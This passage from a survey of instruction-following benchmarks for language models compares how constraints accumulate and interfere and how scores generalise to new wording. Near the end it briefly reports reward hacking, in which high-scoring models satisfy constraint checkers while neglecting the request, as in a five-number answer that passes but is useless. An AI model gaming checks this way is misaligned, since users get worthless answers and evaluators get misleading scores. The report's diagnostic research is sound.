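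Differences between prompts probably explain part of what remains. Of the ComplexIF tasks that Xu and colleagues used for this analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 4% were solved by all of them. CSE's retries are further evidence, since a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again.

Mixing easy and hard constraints within one prompt has the opposite effect. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the two are independent, it meets both 45% of the time. This is less than the $0.7^2=49\%$ expected from their average. CSE combines easy and hard types in the same prompt, so some other effect must more than offset this one.

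Vasileva also compared CSE's all-pass rates with the rates predicted by multiplying the individual constraints' pass rates. The actual rates were 26 points higher for prompts with one constraint and about one point higher for prompts with twelve. With one constraint there is nothing to multiply, so the two rates should be identical. They probably differ because the prediction used each constraint's average pass rate across prompts with any number of constraints, which is much lower than its pass rate when it appears alone. Vasileva calls the excess a base-rate artefact, so it shouldn't count as evidence that models combine short lists of constraints especially well.

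### Small correlations and shared verdicts

The main evidence for independence in CSE is the average correlation of 0.067. Vasileva calculated it for each model separately and allowed for the number of constraints, so it isn't affected by the mixing of models described above. More than half of the 601 pairs had a correlation within 0.05 of zero.

Even a weak correlation matters if it applies to many pairs of constraints. If a model meets each of eight constraints 50% of the time and the constraints are independent, it meets all eight 0.4% of the time. If some prompts are slightly easier than others, giving every pair a correlation of 0.067, the figure rises to about 1.5% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such variation. The product rule would be nearly right for two of these constraints, but too low by a factor of almost four for all eight.

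A single problem, such as the missing tags in CSE or a refusal, can also make several constraints fail together. A refusal contains no table, acrostic or list, so it fails all the constraints that require them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

Shared verdicts probably explain much of the FollowBench gap. Mixing models can't explain it, because the gap concerns only GPT-4. With five constraints, GPT-4 missed 27.7% of them, or 1.4 per answer on average. Only 38.1% of its answers missed any, so a failed answer missed about 3.6 of its five constraints. If constraints failed independently, a failed answer would miss about 1.7. Some of this clustering is by design, since FollowBench's example prompts get a single verdict at every level and many of its reasoning problems are either right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues also averaged over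 categories that differ in difficulty.

Judges can add to the clustering. FollowBench's judge returns all its verdicts on an answer in one list, so its overall impression of the answer could affect every item. The judges in ComplexIF's soft-constraint part also decide all of a task's items together. On the longest of these tasks, which have 15 to 20 items, models met 84% of the items. The product rule predicts they would pass about 6% of these tasks, but they passed 28%. There are only 24 such tasks, and they vary in difficulty, so it isn't clear how much the judges contributed. A builder could find out by having the judge decide the same items in separate calls.

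### Do constraints interfere with each other?

The literature offers two competing explanations for the falling all-pass rate. Under *accumulation*, each constraint is another chance to fail. Under *interference*, constraints make each other harder to meet. Vasileva argues for accumulation because failures in CSE are nearly uncorrelated, but this doesn't rule out interference, because constraints can interfere without their failures being correlated. Suppose a model meets a word limit and a required tone 90% of the time each when given separately, but only 70% of the time each when given together. It might still meet both 49% of the time, as the product rule predicts for independent failures at the lower rates, even though each constraint has made the other harder to meet.

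CSE shows a general effect of this kind. The constraint rate fell from about 71% to 41% with eight constraints, but would have stayed constant if adding constraints didn't affect how often models met each one. Vasileva checked that the longer prompts didn't contain harder types of constraint. Longer lists therefore seem to make individual constraints harder, at least for these models, although some of the decline could come from missing tags, refusals and the output limit.

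CSE's all-pass rate with $k$ constraints is close to $0.707^k$, the product of the single-constraint pass rates. That formula gives 6.2% for eight constraints, where the observed rate was 5.7%, and 1.6% for twelve, where it was 1.4%. The formula fits because two effects it ignores roughly cancel. Constraints were harder to meet in long lists, which lowered the all-pass rate, and failures clustered in certain models and prompts, which raised it. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel in other benchmarks. Cubing ComplexIF's single-constraint pass rate gives 3.7% for three-constraint tasks, but models passed 12.5% of them.

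CSE does provide evidence against conflict between particular pairs of constraints. If meeting one constraint made a model more likely to miss another, their correlation would be negative, and only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. Vasileva reads negative correlations as a sign that two constraints are easier to meet together, but a trade-off between them would produce negative correlations. The test may have missed some conflicts, since any given pair appears in only about 1% of the prompts with four constraints.

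### Evidence for interference in MOSAIC

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (January 2026) supports the interference view with a benchmark called MOSAIC. Its 4,000 prompts ask for a marketing email, a review, a help-page entry or a staff memo about one of eight products. Each prompt lists 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, such as short paragraphs, given keywords or a specified tone. Programs check constraints on format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judges the rest.

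For each of seven models, the researchers looked for pairs of constraints whose results rose or fell together. Some of the correlations were much stronger than the average in CSE, and many were negative:

| Pair of constraints | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read; use given keywords | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.28 |
| Easy to read; use given keywords | Mixtral-8x-7B | −0.32 |
| Use given keywords; avoid other keywords | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.44 |
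| Short paragraphs; short body | Qwen3 8B | +0.78 |
| Begin with a marker; answer in JSON | Qwen3 8B | −0.53 |
| Begin with a marker; answer in JSON | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.63 |

The most convincing conflict is between the requirement that the text be easy to read and the requirement that it include given keywords. The readability formula penalises long words, and the keywords include "noise cancellation" and "convenience", so using them lowers the readability score. This conflict appeared in most of the models, and both constraints failed often enough to measure it.

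The reversed sign in the last two rows is hard to trust as evidence that models handle the same pair differently. Both models began with the marker in 100.00% of the relevant responses, and pass/fail verdicts that never vary can't correlate with anything. The researchers must have calculated these correlations from something other than the final verdicts, perhaps partial scores. For soft constraints, partial scores could also reflect GPT-4o-mini's general impression of each text.

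MOSAIC's correlations also pool prompts with different numbers of constraints. Two constraints that both get harder to follow in longer lists would tend to correlate positively for that reason alone. This can't explain the negative correlations, so they are better evidence of interference than the positive ones.

The order of the constraints seemed to matter too. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on those near the end. This could mean constraints compete for the model's attention. But only lists of 20 have a 20th constraint, so the comparison mixes position with list length. The results for late positions also come from few prompts. Claude and Gemini did very well at position 19 and much worse at position 20, which could easily be noise.

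Vasileva avoided this problem by comparing positions only among prompts of the same length. The average correlation between position and passing was only 0.029 in magnitude, and its sign changed from one length to the next. But CSE pools all its models in this test, so opposite position effects in different models could partly cancel out.

Accumulation explains why the all-pass rate falls even when the constraint rate stays flat. Constraints also interfere with one another, generally as lists get longer in CSE and between a few specific pairs in MOSAIC. Neither benchmark shows how much accumulation and interference each contribute for an ordinary request with a length, a tone and some required content.

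### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the two, a researcher could take one base task and two constraints, A and B, and have the same model answer many times with A alone, with B alone and with both. Programs should check the answers, or a judge should assess A and B in separate calls.

Suppose the model meets A in 80 of 100 answers when it is alone, and B in 60 of 100. With both in the prompt, the results could look like this:

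| A met | B met | Both met | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 48 | Accumulation only |
| 65 | 45 | 29 | Each constraint makes the other harder, but failures are independent |
| 80 | 60 | 58 | Failures share a cause |
| 80 | 60 | 41 | Meeting one constraint makes missing the other more likely |

The researcher should also collect answers to prompts that pair A with an unrelated constraint of similar length. If A's pass rate falls just as much as it did with B, the longer list caused the drop rather than a conflict between A and B. The researcher would then repeat the experiment over many base tasks and models, shuffle the order of the constraints, and calculate each prediction separately for each model and prompt before averaging.

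No published results allow this comparison. Vasileva plans to release all of CSE's prompts and answers, but the main test has only one answer per prompt. The retries come closest, with five answers per prompt from three models. Five are still too few to estimate how often a model meets each constraint in a given prompt. ComplexIF has one final answer per model and task, and each task has its own set of constraints, so it can't show whether a model would have met the same constraint on its own.

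## Constraints that depend on each other or apply to one part of the answer

The constraint rate and the all-pass rate both treat a request's constraints as a flat list. Every constraint always applies, covers the whole answer and stands on its own. ComplexIF still works this way, since Xu and colleagues simply multiply the verdicts on all of a task's constraints. But the tenant writing to the landlord might want things that a flat list can't express:

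| What the tenant wants | What a flat list checks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order: describe the fault, then propose dates | The fault is there; the dates are there | An email that starts with the dates passes |
| Condition: if a plumber is coming, ask for the plumber's number | The email asks for a number | A correct email fails when no plumber is coming |
| Nesting: add a postscript with a phone number in it | There is a postscript; there is a phone number | An email with the number in its first line passes |
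| Scope: keep the first paragraph under 30 words | The email has under 30 words | Almost any complete email fails |

A builder can fix each check by rewording it, for example to "Does the postscript contain a phone number?" But then the checks overlap, as they did for the hotel reviews, and an email without a postscript loses two points for one omission.

### Chains and branches in ComplexBench

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, which is built around this problem. ComplexBench has 1,150 requests, originally in Chinese, and 5,306 yes/no questions for scoring the answers. Its 19 kinds of constraints fall into four types: lexical (such as keywords), format (such as length or JSON), semantic (such as topic or style) and utility. The utility type includes factual accuracy and "helpfulness",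 meaning whether the answer does the base task.

The benchmark also classifies how the constraints fit together:

| Composition | Requests | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 475 | All constraints apply at once | Summarise the news in bullet points, within 100 words |
| Chain | 240 | The model does several tasks in order | Introduce the *Mona Lisa*: first its date, then its background, then its impact |
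| Selection | 350 | A condition decides which branch applies | Describe a painting in English if it shows an animal, otherwise in Chinese |

The other 85 requests combine Chain and Selection. Compositions can also be nested. One request asks for an analysis of a customer's comment, with separate branches for positive and negative comments. The negative branch splits again depending on whether the complaint is about the product itself.

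Annotators wrote the requests by adapting material from real applications and older benchmarks. In their two-branch conditions, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always followed it would have seemed good at handling conditions. To prevent this, the researchers added versions that changed the condition, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse, until the two branches were correct equally often.

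### Withholding credit for the wrong branch

ComplexBench uses programs for the questions they can answer and GPT-4 for the rest. It then adjusts the verdicts. In a Selection, every question about a branch depends on whether the model chose the right branch. In a Chain, every question about a task depends on the questions about the task before it. Let $r_q$ be 1 if the verdict on question $q$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and let $\text{Dep}(q)$ be the questions that $q$ depends on. The adjusted verdict is

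$$r'_q=r_q\prod_{p\in \text{Dep}(q)}r_p,$$

so a single "no" cancels the credit for every question that depends on it. The score is the share of adjusted verdicts that are yes.

Suppose the landlord has written "A plumber can come on Thursday at 10", and the tenant asks a model to reply. If the landlord has offered an appointment, the reply should accept it, thank the landlord, give a phone number for the plumber and have at most 40 words. Otherwise, it should describe the fault and ask for an appointment. The model writes:

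> Dear Mr Hale,
>
> Thank you for your message. The boiler has stopped working. When could someone come to repair it? My number is 020 7946 0018.
>
> Kind regards,
> Ana

The model took the wrong branch, but its email happens to meet most of the constraints in the right one:

| Question | Flat verdict | Adjusted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an email to the landlord? | yes | yes |
| Does it accept the appointment? | no | no |
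| Does it thank the landlord? | yes | no |
| Does it give a phone number? | yes | no |
| Does it have at most 40 words? | yes | no |
| Score | 80% | 20% |

An email that accepts the appointment but leaves out the phone number scores 80% under both methods. Flat scoring therefore gives an email with a small omission the same mark as one that ignores the landlord's offer.

The adjustment can change scores only on benchmarks that give partial credit. It never changes the all-pass rate, because an answer with any "no" has already failed.

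Withholding credit makes more sense for branches than for chains. If the tenant asks for a one-sentence description of the fault followed by a list of dates, and the description takes two sentences, the dates are still useful, but ComplexBench would give no credit for them. TOWER's weights, by contrast, reduce the penalty when one omission causes several failures.

There is some evidence that the adjusted scores match people's judgments better. For ComplexBench, people compared 500 pairs of answers and chose the better one or called a tie. The adjusted scores agreed with these choices 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for unadjusted scores and 51.2% when GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. The adjusted scores agreed with people on 20 more pairs than the unadjusted scores did, but the test doesn't show whether this improvement came from chains or branches.

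A benchmark can also ignore the branch that doesn't apply without withholding any credit. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) does this in training, with a reward that counts only the "active" constraints. A correct answer then loses no points for the unused branch, but the email above could still earn partial credit for its thanks, phone number and length.

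### Results from 2024

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models on ComplexBench. These are the adjusted scores for five of them, in per cent:

| Model | And | Chain | Selection | Chain and Selection | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 60.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 57.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
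| ChatGLM3-6B | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 54.6 |

These models are now old, but the pattern is still informative. GPT-3.5 was less than 4 points behind GPT-4 on And requests but more than 20 points behind on Selection requests. A benchmark with only flat lists of constraints would have made the two look almost equally capable.

The paper says GPT-4 failed to complete 20% of the instructions, but its score of 80.0% is a share of questions. The share of requests that GPT-4 completed without any mistake was probably lower.

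Some of the drop from And to the other columns comes from the scoring, because a "no" cancels other credit only in chains and branches. The prompts also differ in length, averaging 279 characters for And requests and 753 for even the simplest Selection requests. Recalculating the results without this cancellation would isolate the effect of the scoring. However, someone would have to judge all the answers again, because the catalogue entry for Stanford AIMS Lab's *ComplexBench* offers only the models' answers and lists the original verdicts as unavailable.

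A stricter test checked whether models chose the right branch by applying the condition or by luck. The researchers grouped requests that were identical except for the condition, such as the *Mona Lisa* and the galloping horse, and counted a group as passed only if the model got every version completely right. GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups with nested branches, and the smaller models passed none.

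When the researchers split the chains and branches by hand and gave GPT-3.5 one step at a time, its overall score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%. The drop was largest for the most deeply nested requests, from 47.5% to 41.1% on Selection requests with at least three levels. The researchers suggest that mistakes accumulated from one step to the next. They tested this only on GPT-3.5, which is not a strong model.

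*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports that asking models to reason before answering gave little benefit or made results worse for most models without built-in reasoning. Those models tended to paraphrase the request without working out which parts applied. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, did benefit.

### Constraints tied to one section

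*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) presents LIFT-Bench, an October 2026 benchmark from the company AI21 Labs that focuses on the scope of constraints. Most of its 784 tasks ask for a document with a given outline, and each constraint applies to one section.

For example, one task is to write a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. The checkers and the judge receive only that section, so German text elsewhere in the document doesn't count.

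When constraints apply to particular sections, we can define *density* as the number of constraints on a single section. A count over the whole document doesn't distinguish ten constraints spread over ten sections from ten on one section. In the sparsest LIFT-Bench tasks, a constrained section has one or two verifiable constraints, one or two for the judge, or both. In the densest, it can have up to four of each. Documents of the same size share topics and outlines at every density, so a change in the score should come from the constraints rather than the subject.

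The benchmark also has 180 flat tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the entire document. Each has two to ten constraints, while a structured task can have up to 80.

The score for a structured task is

$$0.1\times\text{share of outline checks met}+0.9\times\text{share of other constraints met}.$$

Flat tasks use only the second share. These are average scores, not all-pass rates, which would be lower, especially for documents with many constraints.

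Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, including these six:

| Model | Structured tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 scored 25 points lower on flat tasks than on structured ones, although the flat tasks have far fewer constraints. Among the nine models in the paper's main comparison, it ranked first on structured tasks and fifth on flat ones, while Qwen3.8 rose from seventh to third. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, scored the same as GPT-5.5 on flat tasks.

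The number of constraints doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers compared only tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models in that comparison still did significantly worse on the flat tasks. GPT-5.5 also scored about the same on flat tasks with up to six constraints (0.71) as on those with up to ten (0.72).

But the two kinds of task differ in more than scope. Flat prompts put the constraints in running prose, while structured prompts list them under each section. Structured tasks also give points for copying the outline, which strong models almost always do. A language model generated the constraints for the flat tasks separately. A cleaner test would keep the constraints and layout the same and change only the part of the document they apply to.

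The results for density are easier to interpret. In short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 on the sparsest tasks to 0.93 on the densest, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.71 to 0.47. The researchers also held the number of constraints on a section fixed while increasing the number elsewhere in the document. With each step up in density, the section's score fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. This is some of the better evidence that constraints interfere with one another, and that the effect is much smaller in strong models.

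Scope also makes judging easier, because the judge can check a constraint against only the part of the answer it applies to. On 305 constraints that people had labelled as met or missed, the benchmark's judge, Gemma-4-31B, reached an F1 of 0.73 (averaged over the two labels) with this shorter text and 0.54 with the full request and whole document. It still found only 33 of the 78 missed constraints with the shorter text, compared with 10 with the full text, so some of the near-perfect scores on structured tasks are probably too high.

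Most of LIFT-Bench's constraints concern either format or content, and the content constraints are meant to cover the base task. Under the benchmark's formula, a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful content can score well above zero, although Goldstein and colleagues write that it would score close to zero. The outline counts for 10% of the score, and verifiable and content constraints share the other 90%. If a document had equal numbers of verifiable and content constraints and met only the verifiable ones and the outline, it would score $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$.

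LIFT-Bench takes little work to extend because programs and a language model write all the tasks. The same pipeline also produced LIFT-Train, a training set. Nothing checks whether a task's constraints are compatible with one another, and some combinations are awkward, such as a German section that must repeatedly use the English word "tournament". The benchmark also has no conditional or chained constraints, which the researchers list as a future extension.

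### Entangled constraints in ComplexConstraints

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, instead had experts write everything. Their benchmark, released in June 2026, has only 75 prompts, but each comes with 10 to 40 criteria, for a total of 1,559. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each one.

The prompts imitate office work, and their constraints are hard to separate. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, describes three of them:

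- An Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule. It has to respect days off, language requirements and religious restrictions on preparing pork, have a dishwasher on every night shift, and add staff when new employees are in training.
- A team of six is furnishing an office for £3,000. Each person can spend £500, except the boss, and one employee has a medical need. Desk plants don't count towards the individual budgets.
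- Four members of a film crew have COVID. The model has to write a memo to the crew, a contact-tracing list, a new shooting schedule and a letter to an insurer of the film's completion, called a bond company. The names of the sick crew members can't appear in the memo.

The restaurant prompt is mainly a planning problem, because giving one employee a day off changes who can cover the other shifts. The office prompt contains exceptions, and the film prompt has a constraint on only one of four documents. Some criteria cover requirements that the prompt never states, so they aren't constraints in the usual sense. For example, a manager shouldn't have to explain that an employee who avoids pork for religious reasons shouldn't prepare it. A model that misses such a requirement has misunderstood the situation rather than disobeyed an instruction.

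One expert drafted each prompt with a sample answer, then wrote the criteria. A second expert reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The authors also tested each criterion on the judge. They checked that the judge agreed with their own verdict on a sample answer, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. The tests showed that the judge counted the words "his heart" as breaking a criterion that a poem "avoid alliteration", so the author rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration.

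Mehta and colleagues aim to split the criteria only down to the smallest *meaningful* unit, which they call "maximum viable atomicity". If the restaurant schedule were checked separately for a cook's name and for the word "Friday", for instance, a schedule containing both would pass even if it put the cook on the wrong day.

In early June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest all-pass rate, 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 had 34.9%, and two models had 0%. Scores have risen quickly since then. The leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which includes models from November, has Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%. These are probably all-pass rates, since the June leaderboard used that metric, but the page doesn't label them.

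Qwen3-235B, an older open model, met 73.9% of the individual criteria on a separate set of similar prompts. So 73.7% would be unremarkable as a constraint rate, but it is a big improvement as an all-pass rate. For a typical prompt with 19 criteria, the product rule implies that the best model went from meeting each criterion about 95% of the time to about 98%.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results. It helped Meta build AdvancedIF, another benchmark with human-written criteria, and in a post about its evaluations, it invites laboratories to contact it about building "expert-grade benchmarks". The paper argues that expert-written criteria are better than program checks for evaluation and also useful for training, which gives laboratories a good reason to hire the company. The paper's main training result comes from a single run. However, the 75 prompts and their criteria are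 public, so other researchers can check whether the criteria are fair and run the benchmark with a different judge.

### The cost of realistic dependencies

The most obvious drawback of testing interlocking constraints is the expert labour required. A program can add a word limit to a thousand requests, but someone has to work out whether a restaurant schedule with 18 interlocking constraints is possible, and then write criteria that accept every valid schedule.

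This keeps the benchmarks small. With 75 prompts, an all-pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points, if the prompts are treated as a random sample of similar work. The top seven models in June were within 7 points of one another. Comparing models on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the exact ranking still isn't very reliable.

Scoring is also more error-prone. A judge's small errors affect the all-pass rate more when a prompt has 19 criteria than when it has only a few, and a criterion such as "no shift lacks a dishwasher" requires the judge to read the entire schedule correctly.

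The results are also harder to interpret. If a model buys one desk that is too expensive, it may exceed both the employee's £500 limit and the £3,000 total, so one bad choice looks like two failures. In planning problems, the failed criterion may not identify the constraint that caused the failure. If the only available dishwasher has Friday off, for example, a model may fail the coverage criterion by respecting the day off or fail the day-off criterion by ignoring it, although in both cases it failed to find a schedule that works.

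Dependency-aware scoring doesn't solve this, because it replaces some verdicts with an automatic "no", which hides what the model did after its first mistake. Benchmark builders should publish the original verdicts and the list of dependencies so that others can calculate the score with or without the replacements. Including simpler versions of the hardest prompts also helps. If a model can fill the restaurant's schedule once the days off are removed, it can follow the coverage rule, and its difficulty was in combining that rule with the days off.

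## Testing whether high scores carry over to new constraints and wording

A benchmark score measures how often a model met that benchmark's constraints as they were worded there. Users will write other constraints and phrase them differently, so researchers have tested models on new types of constraint and on new versions of old prompts. They have also trained models directly on the checks used for scoring, which shows how far a constraint score can rise while the answers get worse.

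### New constraints in IFBench

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench to test models on verifiable constraints that they were unlikely to have practised. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint beyond IFEval's 25. Some types came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They fall into seven groups:

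| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Include exactly five numbers |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables |
| Sentence | Make each sentence exactly two words longer than the one before |
| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Copy | Repeat the request, but change its first word |
| Custom | Count from 10 to 50, but print only multiples of 7 |

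The custom constraints are complete tasks. For the other groups, the researchers added one or two constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used only requests that WildChat's public release leaves out, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. People then checked that each request and its constraints were compatible. Scoring works as in IFEval, with strict and loose versions.

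Models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. *STAIF* reports scores on both benchmarks for the same models. Under strict scoring, GPT-4.1 met every constraint on 87.8% of IFEval's prompts but only 38.7% of IFBench's. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the figures were 86.4% and 39.7%.

### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its 25 constraint types rather than the general skill of following instructions. Lower scores on new constraints aren't enough to show this, because the new constraints could be harder.

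Many of IFBench's constraints are clearly harder than IFEval's. The researchers deliberately included challenging ones. For example, requiring words to alternate between odd and even syllable counts restricts every word of an answer, whereas IFEval's ban on commas rules out a single character. Results also vary widely within IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, scored 45.3% on count constraints, 35.2% on format, 13.3% on sentences and 7.0% on words. All these types were new, so novelty can't explain the gap between counts and words.

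The better evidence for overfitting comes from experiments that keep the test the same and change only the training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on IFEval's constraint types but varied the numbers in them. For example, they trained some models on sentence limits from 20 to 40, while the test used limits from 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range of numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked at least as well as training on the test's own range.

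Another experiment trained models on 29 new constraint types combined with 5 to 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest when training included all 25, but IFBench scores changed much less. Training on a benchmark's own constraint types can therefore raise scores on that benchmark without improving performance much elsewhere. Developers do train on them. For example, NVIDIA's report on an earlier model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

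These experiments show that familiarity can inflate an IFEval score, but not how much of GPT-4.1's 49-point gap it explains. Testing the 2023 version of GPT-4 on IFBench would help show this. That model met every constraint on 76.9% of IFEval's prompts when the benchmark was new, so its developers can't have trained it on them. If it also scored around 35% on IFBench, most of GPT-4.1's gap would have to come from IFBench being harder.

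A new benchmark could separate the two explanations by pairing each old constraint type with a new one of similar difficulty, such as a ban on commas with a ban on colons. A model that passes the old constraint but fails the new one has probably learned the old type specifically.

### IFBench scores in 2026

The gap has since narrowed. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%. GPT-4.1 scores only 43.8% even under loose scoring, so the choice of metric can't account for the rise.

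The order of the top scores means little, because a difference of 0.4 percentage points is about one prompt, and a score of 83% on 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 4 points.

The rise is also hard to interpret because, although the models are better, IFBench's constraints and checkers are now public, as IFEval's were. A model can also pass the checks by neglecting the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* tested frontier models for this by having three LLM judges rate how well each answer dealt with the request itself, on a scale from 1 to 10. Models with higher constraint scores tended to get lower ratings.

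All the models did well on the same requests without constraints. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro got a rating of 9.33 for its explanation when the request had no constraint. When the answer also had to contain exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but got a rating of 2.00.

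Some loss of quality is unavoidable with constraints like IFBench's. An explanation that uses only words with a prime number of letters will be worse than a normal one. But a model can easily explain something while including five numbers, so the benchmark should not have counted that answer as a success.

### Cousin prompts in IFEval++

IFEval++, which Dong and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, keeps IFEval's types of constraint and varies the prompts. In a pilot experiment, they varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. When the limit changed from "at most 600" to "at most 610", Qwen3-8B failed many prompts that it had passed, even though the new limit is looser.

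For the full benchmark, a language model wrote nine "cousins" of each IFEval prompt, three by each of these methods:

| Method | Original: a blog post about sleep, at least 400 words | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same request in different words | At least 400 words |
| Distractor | The same request, plus a rule about blank lines between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
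| Reconfiguration | The same post, but with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

Some constraints, such as answering in JSON, have no number to change. For these, reconfiguration changes the task instead.

Automatic rewriting can easily produce prompts that no longer match their checkers, a problem IFEval also had. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini read each new prompt alongside its checking code, and discarded the prompts it flagged. In a test on 900 prompts with deliberate errors, this filter caught 898.

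With the originals, IFEval++ has 541 groups of ten prompts. Its metric, *reliable@k*, counts a group as passed only if the model passes all $k$ of the prompts considered. If $y_j$ is the answer to prompt $j$,

$$\text{reliable@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_1,\dots,y_k \text{ all pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over the groups. Here are made-up results for three groups with $k=4$:

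| Original prompt | Original | Rephrased | With distractor | Reconfigured | reliable@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email without commas | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Blog post, at least 400 words | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| Poem in lower case | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0 |

The model passes all three originals and 10 of the 12 prompts, but its reliable@4 is only 33%.

### How much the changes cost

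Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The most widely quoted result is a drop of "up to 61.8%", which is a relative figure. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% on the original prompts to 22.2% on reliable@10, or by 36 points. GPT-5 was the most reliable model and fell by 17.5 points. The columns in the middle show how often a model passed the original and all three cousins of one kind, in per cent:

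| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

New wording alone lowered Llama's score by about 3 points and GPT-5's by about 5, so strong models have learned more than the exact prompts in IFEval. Distractors and reconfigurations generally lowered scores more, but they can also make a prompt harder, since "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400".

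Much of the drop to reliable@10 follows from requiring ten passes in a row. If GPT-5's failures were independent, its score would be $0.959^{10}\approx66\%$. It scored 78.4% because its failures cluster in certain groups.

A fairer baseline comes from the repeated runs described earlier, in which Dong and colleagues gave models each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Original, one attempt | Same prompt, all ten attempts | Ten cousins, one attempt each |
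|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

The models passed all ten cousin prompts 12 to 18 points less often than they passed all ten attempts at one prompt. This gap is only a rough estimate of how much the changes themselves lowered the pass rate, because the models answered the cousin prompts at a temperature of 0.

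Reliable@10 gives information that ordinary accuracy misses. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10. Models also follow some constraints much less consistently than average pass rates suggest. The six strong models averaged 79.7% on writing entirely in capitals but succeeded on all ten prompts in only 38.7% of the groups, compared with 96.0% for adding a title.

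Developers can train for IFEval++ as well. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. If a program can check the constraint, an application can also improve reliability without training by generating several answers and keeping one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one.

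### Training on the checks

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Constraint checkers can supply the reward with little compute. Pyatkin and colleagues call their version IF-RLVR, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

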